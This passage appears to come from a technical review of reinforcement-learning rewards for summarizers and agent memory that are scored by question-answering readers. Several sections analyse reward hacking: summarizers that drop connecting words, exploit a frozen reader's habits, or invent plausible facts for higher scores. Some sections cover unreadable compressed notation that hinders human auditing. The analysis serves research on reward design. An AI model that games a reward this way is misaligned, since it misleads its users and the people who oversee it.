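Connecting words also take up space. In the earlier example of five facts about the bridge, each fact took eight words, so a limit of 24 words left room for three. Suppose a four-word fragment can convey the same fact less clearly. The reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after reading a full sentence, 0.8 after a fragment and 0.1 if the fact is missing. If a question is equally likely to concern any of the five facts, three full sentences score 0.58 on average and five fragments score 0.80. Fragments score higher as long as the probability after reading one stays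 above 0.58.

Models also drop connecting words when they learn to shorten their own reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) describes training that alternates between rewarding accuracy and rewarding brevity. Words such as "but" and "however" became rarer in the brevity phases and more common again when only accuracy was rewarded. Part of the drop may reflect shorter text, since one of the plotted measures is the total count of "but".

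Rewards for restoring deleted words give a model even less reason to write full sentences. Laban and colleagues point out that a model trained on coverage alone gains nothing from using punctuation, articles or pronouns, because their procedure doesn't blank these out.

### Selecting words and chunks

Arumae and Liu's extractive summarizers can produce text like this because they select words or short chunks instead of sentences. In the 2019 system, software parses each sentence into its grammatical parts and keeps dividing any part longer than five words. Take this source sentence: "Inspectors found cracks in two piers last week, so the city closed the Varna bridge to all traffic on Monday." A typical parse gives ten chunks:

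Inspectors / found / cracks in two piers / last week / so / the city / closed / the Varna bridge / to all traffic / on Monday

The four single-word chunks are the first subject, both verbs, and the word that links cause to effect. The model can drop any of them and still keep the phrases that answer questions.

Arumae and Liu found that 70% of their chunks were single words, 9% had two words, 7% had three, 6% had four and 8% had five, for an average of 1.7 words. In the model trained without questions, chunks still gave better ROUGE scores than single words.

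Their reader also did little to encourage connected text. It turns each selected word or chunk into a vector (a list of numbers) and answers from a weighted sum of these vectors, which is the same in any order. In the 2019 system, the vectors come from a network that has read the whole article, so they can contain information about neighbouring words that the summary leaves out. The reader may then answer correctly from fragments that wouldn't be enough on their own. The 2018 reader avoided this problem by processing only the selected words.

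To encourage longer spans, both systems penalize switches between selected and unselected words:

$$R_f = -\sum_{t=2}^{n} |y_t - y_{t-1}|$$

Here $n$ is the number of source words, and $y_t$ is 1 if the summary includes word $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each change from 0 to 1 or back costs one point. These are two selections of six words from the 20-word sentence above:

| Selection | Labels | Penalty |
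|---|---|---|
| the city closed the Varna bridge | 00000000011111100000 | 2 |
| Inspectors, cracks, closed, Varna bridge, Monday | 10100000000101100001 | 8 |

The contiguous selection is grammatical but answers none of the three earlier questions about the bridge. The scattered selection lets a reader who guesses answer two of them, which scores 0.67 if answers must match the exact wording. If the total reward subtracts a fixed weight from this score for each switch, the scattered selection gets the higher reward whenever the weight is below 0.11.

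The researchers tried weights of 10, 20 and 50 in 2018. If these multiplied the raw count, even a weight of 10 would subtract 20 points for each extra span in the middle of an article, more than the other terms could plausibly offset. Their program therefore probably scales the count, especially since their published example has three separate spans.

That example comes from a report on the Grand National, a British horse race that Leighton Aspell won on Many Clouds. Arumae and Liu's summarizer selected "ending for record breaking jockey AP McCoy", "won the Grand National on" and "ridden by jockey Leighton Aspell". Read in sequence, the first two spans wrongly suggest that McCoy won. The selection also omits the winning horse and cuts off "Saturday" after "on". Yet these 17 words involve only six switches, compared with up to 34 if no two were adjacent.

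The penalty counts the edges of spans, regardless of whether they fall at the end of a phrase or sentence or whether two spans make sense side by side. Even a complete sentence can be incoherent on its own. For example, "He denied it" is unclear without the sentence that identifies him and the accusation. Arumae and Liu intended their summaries to be highlighted in the article, where a person can read the words in between. A reader that receives only the highlighted words can't use the rest of the article to correct the mistake about McCoy.

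### Getting the summarizer to write sentences

The oldest remedy for abstractive summarizers is to keep training them partly to imitate reference summaries, as Paulus and colleagues did with their mixed loss. This penalizes a model that stops giving "so" or "the" enough probability, because it predicts the references less well. But it requires references, and it acts on the model's predictions for human text, not on the fragments the model writes itself. Scialom and colleagues gave imitation half the weight, and their equal-weight mix of rewards still made summaries less readable.

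Laban and colleagues instead reward fluency directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on news and used it to measure how surprising a summary's wording is. If $\ell(S)$ is this measure for summary $S$, the score is

$$F(S) = 1 - \frac{\ell(S) - \ell_{low}}{\ell_{high} - \ell_{low}}$$

The two constants are the ideal value and the highest expected value. If they were 2 and 6, a summary with a value of 3 would score 0.75.

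The fluency score is higher for ordinary sentences than for compressed ones, even when people wrote both. The headline "Carlos Ghosn will appear in public for the first time since his arrest" scored 0.75, while "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap" scored 0.16. Coverage has five times the weight of fluency in the full reward, so a 0.12 gain in coverage offsets this difference of 0.59. For an article with 20 blanks, a summary in the second style would get a higher reward than one in the first if it restored three more of them.

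A summary also loses 2 points if any sequence of three words occurs twice, and another 2 if the model reaches the length limit without producing the marker that ends a summary. In the finished models, 2% of summaries broke the first rule and 5% broke the second. But the end marker only shows that the model stopped within the length limit. One published summary of a villa on Lake Garda includes "This villa with gazebo and al fresco dining options." and ends with "For about 18 million Euros." Neither is a complete sentence, but the second rule wouldn't penalize them if the marker followed.

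In the blind check of 200 summaries described earlier, 18% of the Summary Loop's had at least one ungrammatical sentence, compared with 7% and 15% for the two systems trained on reference summaries. Laban and colleagues explain that a language model gives high scores to likely sequences of words, which aren't necessarily grammatical. They suggest adding a parser or a model trained on judgements of grammar.

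A grammar check would still leave some incoherent text. One article reports that the singer Bobby Brown told an audience his daughter was awake, although her family said her condition hadn't changed. The summary includes "She was the singer. She was going to be awake ..." A grammar check would catch only the last of these sentences. The other two are grammatical, but the first is false and the second makes little sense.

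Developers can also limit how far the summarizer drifts from the model it started as. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities of summary $y$ under the current model and the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the limit. If training has made a fragmentary summary 100 times as probable, the logarithm is 4.6. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the penalty is 0.09, less than the 0.20 the summary gains if it lets the reader answer one more question out of five.

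Jeong and colleagues used a limit of this kind in all their reinforcement-learning runs, but they report that training on the stepwise scores without the exam result eventually produces "telegraphic strings". One of those scores is the average increase in the probability of each summary token when the model can see the source. A word like "the" is about as probable either way, so it lowers the average. If six content words each gain 2 and four connecting words gain nothing, the average is 1.2, and dropping the connecting words raises it to 2.0. Jeong and colleagues explain similarly that the score rises for text a language model wouldn't expect without the source. Model judges rated their summaries for usefulness, truthfulness and consistency, but not readability.

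A tighter limit may cause a different problem. Jeong and colleagues argue that if the answers take up only part of the space, a model held close to its starting point can fill the rest with fluent text that the source doesn't support. Their argument is theoretical, but it suggests that fluency and accuracy need separate checks.

### Does the reader itself reward readable text?

Scialom and colleagues expect a question-answering reward to encourage readability to some extent. Their reader model was trained on ordinary language, so it should have trouble finding answers in badly written text. The earlier shuffling test by Eyal and colleagues supports this, but shuffling also breaks up short phrases, which disjointed fragments leave intact.

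Scialom and colleagues' comparison with human ratings, given earlier, is a more direct test. The scores correlate with readability partly because readable summaries also tend to be relevant. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.77. To remove this effect, let $a$ be the correlation of a score with readability, $b$ its correlation with relevance and $c$ the correlation between the two ratings. The remaining link with readability is the partial correlation:

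$$\frac{a - bc}{\sqrt{(1-b^2)(1-c^2)}}$$

| Score | Readability | Relevance | Readability, allowing for relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's confidence | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Token F1 of the reader's answers | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Language model's score for the text | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The first two rows use questions from the article. The reader's confidence is weakly linked to readability, but the correctness of its answers isn't, as we would expect if a reader can extract answers from badly written text. A language model's score, which ignores the questions, is more strongly linked to readability than either. The claim therefore has some support for confidence rewards and none for accuracy rewards. The support for confidence rewards is limited because it comes from summarizers that weren't trained on a reader's answers, so they couldn't have learned which fragments score well.

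### Is it a fault if only a machine reads the summary?

Developers of prompt compressors, which shorten text for language models, disagree about whether the compressed text needs to be fluent. *Dynamic Compressing Prompts for Efficient Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves fluency and grammar out of the reward, arguing that language models can do without them and that omitting them allows stronger compression. *Cmprsr* (2025) combines a length reward with a score for how well a model can predict the expected output from the compressed text, and has no separate term for grammar. *PIS* (2025) does reward fluency, along with brevity and shared words.

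*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* provides the best evidence that models can use text that people struggle to read. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to compress documents for another model and ignore human readability. The compressed texts mixed languages, abbreviations, emoji and mathematical symbols. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro compressed ten long texts, each with three multiple-choice questions. University students answered less accurately from the compressed versions than from the originals, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. A fluency reward would have scored these versions poorly, because their perplexity under Llama-3-8B, a smaller language model, was 177, compared with 11 for ordinary summaries (lower means more predictable).

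The advantage over ordinary summaries was small in a test of agent memory, where a model answered questions about long conversations:

| Memory | Tokens per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | 2,820 | 64.8% |
| Ordinary summaries | 1,366 | 61.1% |
| Compressed notation | 1,382 | 62.5% |

The notation gained 1.5 points at almost the same length, in a test of only ten conversations. It can also take more reasoning to read. On one set of questions, DeepSeek's model wrote 473 tokens of reasoning per answer with the original text, 773 with GPT-5.4's compressed version and 2,493 with Kimi's. This offsets some of the tokens saved by compression.

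Even unreadable notation can show how facts relate. Zhu and colleagues ask for symbols in place of conjunctions, which can preserve those relations. In a compressed court judgment, an arrow connects "lend qual" to "Joint liab", meaning that a company lent out its business qualification and is therefore jointly liable. The bridge report could likewise become "inspectors→cracks ⇒ Varna bridge closed Mon", which keeps the finder, the order and the cause. The earlier fragments lose all three, which a machine reader needs as much as a person does.

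Perhaps agents use such shorthand only when space is tight. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gives three examples in which one AI agent describes a machine-learning method to another in at most 64 tokens. The description is a short English sentence for a simple task with tabular data, but dense shorthand for a custom language model. In all three cases, the second agent matched the first one's performance.

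The main argument for readable summaries is that people can inspect them. Jeong and colleagues keep the memory in human-readable text and recommend routine audits for bias and sensitive personal information. Each update builds on the previous summary, so an early misreading can grow. Zhu and colleagues warn that their notation may change the effect of a text in unexpected ways, which could be dangerous in safety-critical uses.

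An auditor could ask a model to translate the notation, but would then have to trust the translation. If the notation shows clearly how the facts are related, the auditor can at least check the translation against it. With fragments such as "cracks found, Varna bridge closed, inspectors, Monday", the model has to guess how the facts are related, and the agent may have acted on a different interpretation.

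## Can the reader succeed without information from the source?

A reader can answer a question correctly even when the summary contains nothing relevant from the source. Suppose a summary of a long report on the Varna bridge omits the reason the bridge closed. The reader may still answer "inspectors found cracks", either from prior knowledge of the news story or because cracks are a common reason for closing a bridge. The summary then gets credit for the reader's guess.

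The summarizer may instead write that inspectors found cracks, because that reason is common in reports about closed bridges. The reader then answers correctly from the summary, but the summarizer invented the statement rather than taking it from the source. The statement is true here, but guessing this way would produce a false reason for a bridge that closed for painting.

Taking the summary away shows how much the reader can guess. It doesn't reveal invention, which only a comparison with the source can detect.

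### What the reader can answer with no text

Arumae and Liu (2019) tested how well their reader filled in blanks when given different inputs. They trained it on one set of articles and tested it on another. Its input was no text, the whole article, a summary from the model trained without questions, or a "gold" extract made of the source words that also occur in the human summary. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the held-out articles.

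| Missing word | No text | Model's summary | Gold extract | Whole article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb | 34.9 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 35.7 |
| Subject or object | 24.4 | 31.2 | 48.6 | 43.3 |
| Name | 15.8 | 32.7 | 54.0 | 46.3 |

With no text, the reader filled in more than three quarters as many verbs correctly as it did with the gold extract. A sentence such as "Inspectors ____ cracks" leaves few sensible verbs. Giving the reader the whole article raised its accuracy on verbs by less than a point, so it hardly used the article to fill them in. Names are much harder to guess, and the gold extract raised accuracy on them by 38 points, compared with 10 for verbs.

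On the articles used for training, the reader restored 68.1% of the verbs and 61.0% of the names with no text, so it had memorized many of the answers. Reinforcement learning computes its rewards on training articles, where the gold extract added only 24 points for names and 9 for verbs. Developers can avoid the problem by training the reader and the summarizer on different documents, as Jeong and colleagues did with their critic.

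Guessable questions mostly weaken the reward without making it favor worse summaries. If the reader makes the same guess whichever summary it sees, the guess cancels out when training compares two summaries. This may be why questions about verbs gave the best ROUGE scores on Daily Mail in the earlier comparison, even though they were the easiest to guess.

### Subtracting the guesses

The usual correction is to score the reader without a summary and subtract that from the score with one. The Summary Loop subtracts 0.334, the fraction of blanks its model fills correctly without a summary. Suppose a summary of one article raises the share of questions a reader answers correctly from 85% to 90%, and a summary of another article raises it from 20% to 60%. The first summary has the higher uncorrected score, but the second improved the reader's score by 40 percentage points, compared with 5 for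 the first.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, applied the subtraction to the log-likelihood of the answer, as *MaxIM* does. Their small model reads and answers in the same way as MemAgent. If $x$ is the question, $M$ the final memory and $a$ the correct answer, the gain is

$$g = \frac{1}{|a|}\big[\log p(a \mid x, M) - \log p(a \mid x, \varnothing)\big]$$

The model makes eight runs per question. Each run that ends in a correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus based on $g$, which favors memories that make the answer more probable. The bonus raised scores by 2 to 3 points on three of four long-document tests, compared with rewarding the answer alone.

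The subtraction can't explain much of that improvement. The researchers rescale $g$ by subtracting its average over the successful runs for the same question. The second term is identical in all those runs, so it cancels, as it does in the self-critical method. The second term can make a difference only when exactly one run succeeds.

Jeong and colleagues report that subtracting the no-summary score increased the spread of scores within a paper from 0.043 to 0.351. But the no-summary score is constant for each paper, and subtracting a constant can't change the spread. The two versions they compared probably differed in some other way, which may also account for part of the improvement in correlation described earlier.

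The baseline is mainly useful for measurement. It shows how much of a score comes from the summary, and it makes scores on easy and hard documents comparable. It can't restore a training signal when the reader already knows the answers, so developers need different questions in that case.

### Newer documents and harder questions

Testing a reader on documents published after it was trained prevents it from answering from memory. Jeong and colleagues collected 2,196 papers from March to September 2026, and their reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025. Without a summary, it still answered 67.5% of the four-option questions correctly. It could use general knowledge and clues in the options, such as their length.

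The researchers then had a model rewrite the wrong options so that all four options were within 10% of each other in length, with one or two slightly longer than the correct one. They also shuffled the options. Accuracy without a summary fell to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from chance. Most of the guessing would have remained if they had only used new documents.

The problem is just as large in a test of conversation memory that Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*. Their reader, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, chose the correct answer from four options 81.4% of the time with an empty memory. Harder wrong options lowered this to 60.2%, still far above chance.

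Developers can also discard questions that a model answers from memory. *ConvMem* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues dropped questions from the data behind MemAgent if base models always got them right without the documents. The paper also describes a case that suggests some recall remained. When asked which of two filmmakers was known for animation, MemAgent answered "Levni Yilmaz", which matched the dataset's answer, although the document called him "Lev Yilmaz". This is a single example from the developers of a rival method, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

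### Letting the reader decline to answer

Harder options still leave a reader that must pick something. The reading test for *MaxIM* therefore lets the reader decline, which earns 0. A correct answer earns 1 point and, as noted earlier, a wrong one costs a third of a point. A reader that picks at random among the four substantive options is right a quarter of the time, so its expected score is

$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \left(-\tfrac13\right) = \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 0$$

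With $m$ options, the penalty that makes random guessing worthless is $1/(m-1)$. If the reader has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - \frac{1-p}{3} = \frac{4p-1}{3}$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above 25%, so a reader maximizing its score would answer even on weak evidence. A penalty of 3 points would make answering worthwhile only when $p$ is above 75%. Jeong and colleagues instead instruct the reader to pick a substantive option only if the summary contains sufficient evidence.

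The instruction has a large effect. The first column of figures shows how often the reader was right when it had to choose, and the second shows how often it answered when it could decline.

| What the reader saw | Correct when forced to choose | Questions answered when free to decline |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 27.6% | 8% |
| 100-token summary, untrained model | 88.3% | 8% |
| 500-token summary, full method | 92.1% | 68% |

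When the reader had to answer every question, a short, poor summary raised its accuracy from near chance to 88%, though the reader judged that such summaries supported an answer to only 8% of the questions. The researchers explain that any summary reveals the paper's topic, which lets the reader rule out implausible options from general knowledge. A no-summary baseline can't detect this guessing, because the guesses depend on the summary. The reader may also have declined too readily when the summary held partial evidence. But without the option to decline, every method and every length scored between 87.7% and 94.0%, so a training reward based on these scores would have barely distinguished good summaries from bad ones.

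The reader scored 0.07 on the 100-token summaries under the penalty rule, but it would have scored 0.84 if it had answered every question at 88.3% accuracy. So most of the protection against guessing comes from the reader following its instructions, and another reader might follow them less closely.

Yao and colleagues found a similar gap with a reader that judged whether a text supports a claim. They kept a quarter of each document's sentences, chosen for relevance to one claim, and tested the reader on other claims about the same document. The reader gave the right verdict 25 points more often than when they deleted sentences at random.

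They then scored the same answers by what the remaining text could support. If the cuts had removed all the evidence for a claim, the right answer became "not enough information". The advantage disappeared, with a difference of −1.0 point and a margin of error of about 3 points. The selected sentences had helped the reader reach correct verdicts that those sentences didn't support.

A program that deletes single words instead of sentences had the same effect. When no more than a fifth of the important words in the evidence survived, the reader accepted 56.0% of the true claims after word deletion, compared with 26.8% after random sentence deletion. These experiments compared ways of shortening text and did not train a summarizer, but a reward for correct verdicts would have credited all of those answers.

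A text of the same length on the same subject that lacks the evidence is a better baseline than an empty page. Yao and colleagues compared such texts with versions that included the evidence. Accuracy was 50 points higher with the evidence on the claims above and 18 points higher on claims about clinical trials, so the reader does use evidence when it has it. The drawback is that someone has to mark which sentences contain the evidence for each question.

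### Text that predicts the answers but ignores the source

When the reader is strict, the summarizer rather than the reader has an incentive to guess. Suppose the summarizer has lost the reason for the bridge closure, but knows that 60% of such closures follow the discovery of cracks. If it leaves the reason out, the reader declines to answer and scores zero. If it writes that inspectors found cracks, the reader answers, and the expected score is (4 × 0.6 − 1)/3, or 0.47. Under this rule, an invented statement raises the expected score whenever it has more than a one-in-four chance of leading the reader to the right option. The no-summary baseline doesn't remove this gain, because the reader would also have declined without a summary.

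The theoretical argument in *MaxIM* is more general, and starts from the earlier point that text which adds nothing about the answers costs no reward. Split the summary $Z$ into a part $Z_Y$, which comes from the source $X$ and bears on the answers $Y$, and a part $Z_N$, which the model makes up to go with the first. If $Z_N$ depends on the source only through $Z_Y$, then

$$H(Y \mid Z_Y, Z_N) = H(Y \mid Z_Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Z; X) = I(Z_Y; X)$$

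The first equation states that point. The second means that the made-up part also adds no information about the source, even though it makes the summary longer.

This has a limit because the summarizer sees only the source, so its summary can't carry more information about the answers than it carries about the source: $I(Z;X) \ge I(Z;Y)$. A story unconnected to the document can't reliably predict answers that differ from one document to the next. Invention raises the reward when the answer is partly predictable and the reader doesn't make that prediction itself, as with the cracks.

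Han and colleagues took questions with a supporting passage and had a model write two false versions of each passage. Their score ranked the true passage first at least 95% of the time. This result doesn't contradict the argument above, because the false versions changed the fact that the question asked about, so they no longer led to the right answer. The experiment didn't test invented text that does lead to the right answer, which is the case that matters here.

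### A reward for staying close to the source

To discourage invention, Jeong and colleagues add a reward for text that becomes more probable because of what the summarizer has just read. If $z_t$ is the new summary, $z_{t-1}$ the previous one and $o_t$ the latest piece of text, the grounding score is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{|z_t|}\sum_i \big[\log q(z_{t,i} \mid z_{t,<i}, z_{t-1}, o_t) - \log q(z_{t,i} \mid z_{t,<i})\big]$$

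Here $z_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th token of the summary, $z_{t,<i}$ are the tokens before it, and $q$ is the critic's probability. In the second term, the words "not available" replace the previous summary and the new text.

Suppose the text names the mayor as Petrova. The critic might give "Petrova" a probability of 0.5 with the text and 0.001 without it, which adds 6.2 to the sum. It might give an invented name, "Ivanova", a probability of 0.001 without the text and even less with it, which lowers the sum.

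Given a good summary of a paper and one with altered claims, the critic scored the good one higher about 96% of the time. With only the first term of the formula, the figure was about 69%. In dialogues, the full score was higher for the better of the two in 84% of pairs.

The score has two weaknesses. It compares each summary with the previous summary and the latest text, not with the whole source, so an invented claim that survives one update looks well supported at the next. It also measures how probable the wording is, not whether the claim is true. For example, a text that mentions "safety checks" makes the word "cracks" more probable, even if the inspectors found none.

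### How much did the summarizers invent?

The researchers checked the argument by having one model split the final summaries into individual claims and another, GPT-4.1, compare each claim with the source. In each case, the remaining percentage consists of claims that the source neither supported nor contradicted.

| Training | Papers: supported | Papers: contradicted | Dialogue: supported | Dialogue: contradicted |
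|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 98.0% | 0.5% | 84.4% | 11.0% |
| Imitation | 75.0% | 11.6% | 83.7% | 9.0% |
| Task reward alone | 98.4% | 0.7% | 87.5% | 7.0% |
| Task reward and predictability of answers | 98.4% | 0.6% | 89.8% | 6.5% |
| Predictability and grounding, no task reward | 98.1% | 0.8% | 85.2% | 10.5% |
| Full method | 97.5% | 1.1% | 91.8% | 4.3% |

On scientific papers, the predicted failure didn't appear. About 98% of claims had support after training on the task reward alone, the same as before training. The share was slightly lower with the grounding score added, and a second judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, found the same pattern (98.1% for the task reward alone, 96.8% for the full method). The grounding score greatly improved the reading results described earlier, but not by reducing unsupported claims. It may have helped the summarizer keep old facts while adding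 new ones, since GPT-4.1 rated the consistency of the updates 7.6 out of 10 with the grounding score and 6.0 without it.

Imitation, which used no reader's reward, was the only method that made up a lot of information when summarizing papers. The model's errors accumulated over 25 updates, which is the weakness of imitation that Paulus and colleagues had identified.

Summarizers have more room to invent details when the source is a dialogue. The researchers trained a model on real chat logs to play a user with hidden goals, moods and constraints that change during the conversation. The summarizer sees only the conversation and records what the user seems to want and feel. The task reward is another model's rating of how well that record matches the hidden truth, so the summarizer gets credit even for lucky guesses. GPT-4.1 separately checked whether the conversation alone supported the record's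 claims, which it doesn't for a lucky guess.

Even here, the task reward didn't lead to more invented claims. The share of contradicted claims fell from 11.0% to 7.0% with the task reward alone and to 4.3% with the full method. In the fairest test of the grounding score, adding it to an otherwise identical method lowered the share from 6.5% to 4.3%, well beyond the reported margins of error. Without the task reward, the grounding score helped very little.

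These percentages make the improvement look larger than it would to someone reading the records. The full method's records contained 40 supported claims on average, compared with 23 for the task reward alone. The percentages imply roughly two contradicted claims per record in both cases, so the full method didn't clearly reduce the number of false claims.

Guessing may also help early in a conversation, when the summarizer knows little about the user. After five turns, GPT-4.1 judged the task-reward model's records more useful than the untrained model's in 82% of cases and more truthful in 71%. For the full method, the figures were 80% and 79%. The difference in usefulness between the two trained models is small for 96 conversations, but the researchers attribute it to guesses about the user.

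A high reward can hide such differences. The version trained with MemAgent's credit rule scored 8.98 out of 10 on the task rating and the full method scored 9.00, but the source contradicted 9.4% of the claims from the MemAgent version and 4.3% of those from the full method.

Correct answers are evidence that a summary contains useful content, but not that every statement in it is true. For papers, the full method's summaries contained about 55 claims each, and the reader answered five questions. Even if every answer drew on three separate claims, the questions would leave about 40 untested. A reward that checks each claim against the source would cover those, but it couldn't replace the questions, because a summary of true but trivial details would pass.

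## Do the gains carry over to other readers and to people?

A summarizer trained with one frozen reader can raise its reward in ways that help no other reader. Suppose a report says that the inspection of the Varna bridge is on Friday and the closure is on Monday, and the reader tends to answer "when" questions with the last day in the text. The summarizer can then earn reward on a question about the closure by putting Monday last, even if it drops the words that connect Monday with the closure. A reader without this tendency would have to guess between the two days.

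The earlier bound separates gains of this kind from gains in information. If $Z$ is the summary, $Y$ the correct answers and $q$ the reader, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\log q(Y \mid Z)] = -H(Y \mid Z) - D_q$$

$H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty an ideal reader would still have, and $D_q$ is reader $q$'s average divergence from that ideal. Only a lower $H(Y \mid Z)$ means more information for other readers too. If training raises the reward by 0.8 bits with the training reader and by 0.3 bits with another, the 0.5-bit difference comes entirely from the divergence terms, because both readers saw the same summaries.

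A proper test therefore uses a different reader from the one in training. It should also use different kinds of question, since a summarizer can learn what a question writer tends to ask, and have people use the summaries for tasks they might really need to do. Jeong and colleagues gave *MaxIM* an exam on new scientific papers but kept the same reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the base model for the summarizer and the critic. Some of the rise from 31% to 66% could be adaptation to that model.

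### Other models as readers

*SUMONE* reports a broader test. Its summarizer learned to help one model, Qwen3.5-9B, reconstruct hidden text. Without training it further, the researchers then gave it to agents built on four models from other companies and compared the results with those of agents that summarized their own records. The first row shows the Qwen agent from the earlier experiments.

| Agent's model | Web search: full record | Own summaries | *SUMONE* | Software repair: full record | Own summaries | *SUMONE* |
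|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

*SUMONE* beat the agents' own summaries in all eight comparisons using the new models, by 0.03 to 0.08. Its lead averaged 0.06 on web search and 0.05 on software repair, compared with 0.04 and 0.03 for the Qwen agent. The lead should have shrunk with other models if the summarizer had mainly learned Qwen's habits.

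It's harder to tell how much of the gain from training carries over to other agents, because the researchers didn't try the untrained summarizer with the other four. With the Qwen agent, training the small summarizer raised the web-search score from 0.29 to 0.48. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which shows the largest lead on software repair, isn't an entirely new model because it graded the reconstructions during training.

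*SUMONE*'s lead also varied with the harness, the program that gives an agent its tools and context. With the Qwen agent on web search, *SUMONE* beat the agent's own summaries by 0.07 in one harness, 0.04 in another and 0.01 in a third. In OpenAI's Codex, the two tied at 0.47.

This summarizer's gains carried over less well to new kinds of questions than to new readers, since training lowered its scores on questions that require combining information from several past conversations.

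### A better record and a less satisfied user

Jeong and colleagues' dialogue experiment is the clearest case in which the trained measure did not match how useful the summaries were. The trained measure was the task reward described earlier. Here, Gemini 3.0 Flash rated from 1 to 10 how well a record of up to 1,024 tokens matched the simulated user's hidden state. For the test, the researchers gave the record to a frozen assistant that otherwise saw only the previous exchange and the user's latest message. GPT-4.1 then rated the user's satisfaction from the transcript and hidden states, without seeing the record.

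Without a record, satisfaction averaged 8.58 out of 10 over 500 conversations. The last column shows the change from that average. The middle column shows how often GPT-4.1, in a separate comparison, judged the final record more useful than the untrained model's.

| Training | Match with hidden state | Judged more useful | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 8.32 | – | −0.09 |
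| Imitation | 8.31 | 37.6% | −0.04 |
| Task reward alone | 8.79 | 79.8% | −0.30 |
| Task reward, MemAgent's credit rule | 8.98 | 66.4% | −0.28 |
| Task reward and predictability | 8.76 | 72.2% | −0.18 |
| Predictability and grounding, no task reward | 8.33 | 40.8% | 0.00 |
| Full method | 9.00 | 73.8% | +0.05 |

Training on the task reward alone raised the match score from 8.32 to 8.79. The gain carried over to new users, with the model scoring 8.90 on 200 conversations with users held out from the simulator's training. But learning what the reward measured wasn't enough to help the assistant, which satisfied users less with this model's records than with none. GPT-4.1 nevertheless judged these records the most useful of all.

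Jeong and colleagues explain that an inaccurate record leads the assistant to make false assumptions, which can be worse than knowing nothing. The reward depends only on the last record, but the assistant reads a new one at every turn. If the summarizer wrongly guesses at turn 4 that the user is an expert and corrects this by the end, the guess doesn't lower the reward, but it may already have made several replies worse. The full method discourages such guesses by scoring every update.

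This explanation is plausible, though the error rates given earlier support it only partly. The untrained model's records had the highest share of contradicted claims, yet they did less harm than records written after training on the task reward alone. The error rates cover only the final records, so they don't show how many errors the assistant saw along the way. The assistant may also have relied more on some records than on others, which the experiment didn't measure.

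The reported p-value of 0.008 for the drop of 0.30 implies a standard error of about 0.11, so the full method's gain of 0.05 is too small to count as a benefit. Its lead of 0.35 over the task reward alone is much better supported (p = 0.001). The stepwise scores therefore prevented harm, but the experiment doesn't establish that the record helped.

The results look better for the 158 conversations that took at least ten turns without a record, where the full method raised satisfaction by 0.11 and the task reward alone lowered it by 0.37. However, the researchers chose these conversations by how long the assistant took without a record, so the group includes some in which that assistant was unlucky, and any rerun would tend to look better. Even the task-reward model, which lowered satisfaction, shortened these conversations from 12.6 turns to 10.8.

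No people took part in these conversations. The assistant also saw only a narrow part of the dialogue, so the record mattered more than it would for an assistant that can reread everything.

### People answering questions from highlights

Arumae and Liu tested their question-trained summarizer on people. They divided 80 CNN articles evenly among four systems. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an article with its summary and filled in three blanks in sentences from the human-written abstract. Each blank replaced a main verb, a subject or object, or a name. Five workers did each task and also rated how informative the summary was.

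| Summary | Correct answers | Seconds per question | Informativeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human abstract | 87.3% | 69.5 | 4.23 |
| Highlights, trained with questions about names | 62.3% | 95.0 | 2.14 |
| Highlights, trained without questions | 53.7% | 87.9 | 1.76 |
| Abstractive system | 52.3% | 100.9 | 2.14 |

Workers' answers were 8.6 points more accurate with the question-trained highlights than with those from the extractor trained only on labels, and 10 points more accurate than with the abstractive system's summaries. Yet workers rated the question-trained highlights and the abstractive summaries equally informative.

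The sample is small for a gap of this size. Twenty articles, with three questions each and five workers per question, give at most 300 answers per system. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the 8.6-point gap would be about 4 points. If the five workers always agreed about a question, there would be only 60 independent results and the standard error would be about 9 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between these. The systems also had different articles, so one may have had easier questions than another.

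Workers could also read the whole article, with the extracted words in bold, so the test measures how well highlights guide a reader, not whether a summary can replace the source. No group worked from the article alone, so we can't tell whether any of the machine summaries helped.

The questions also resembled the training questions, since both came from blanking out words in human abstracts. This favoured the question-trained system, but it favoured the human abstracts even more because they contained the sentences the questions came from. The result is therefore modest evidence that a reward from a weak model reader can help people with the same kind of exercise, but it provides little evidence about other uses.

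People can also fail where a model reader succeeds, as the students did with Zhu and colleagues' compressed notation.

### What else people do with summaries

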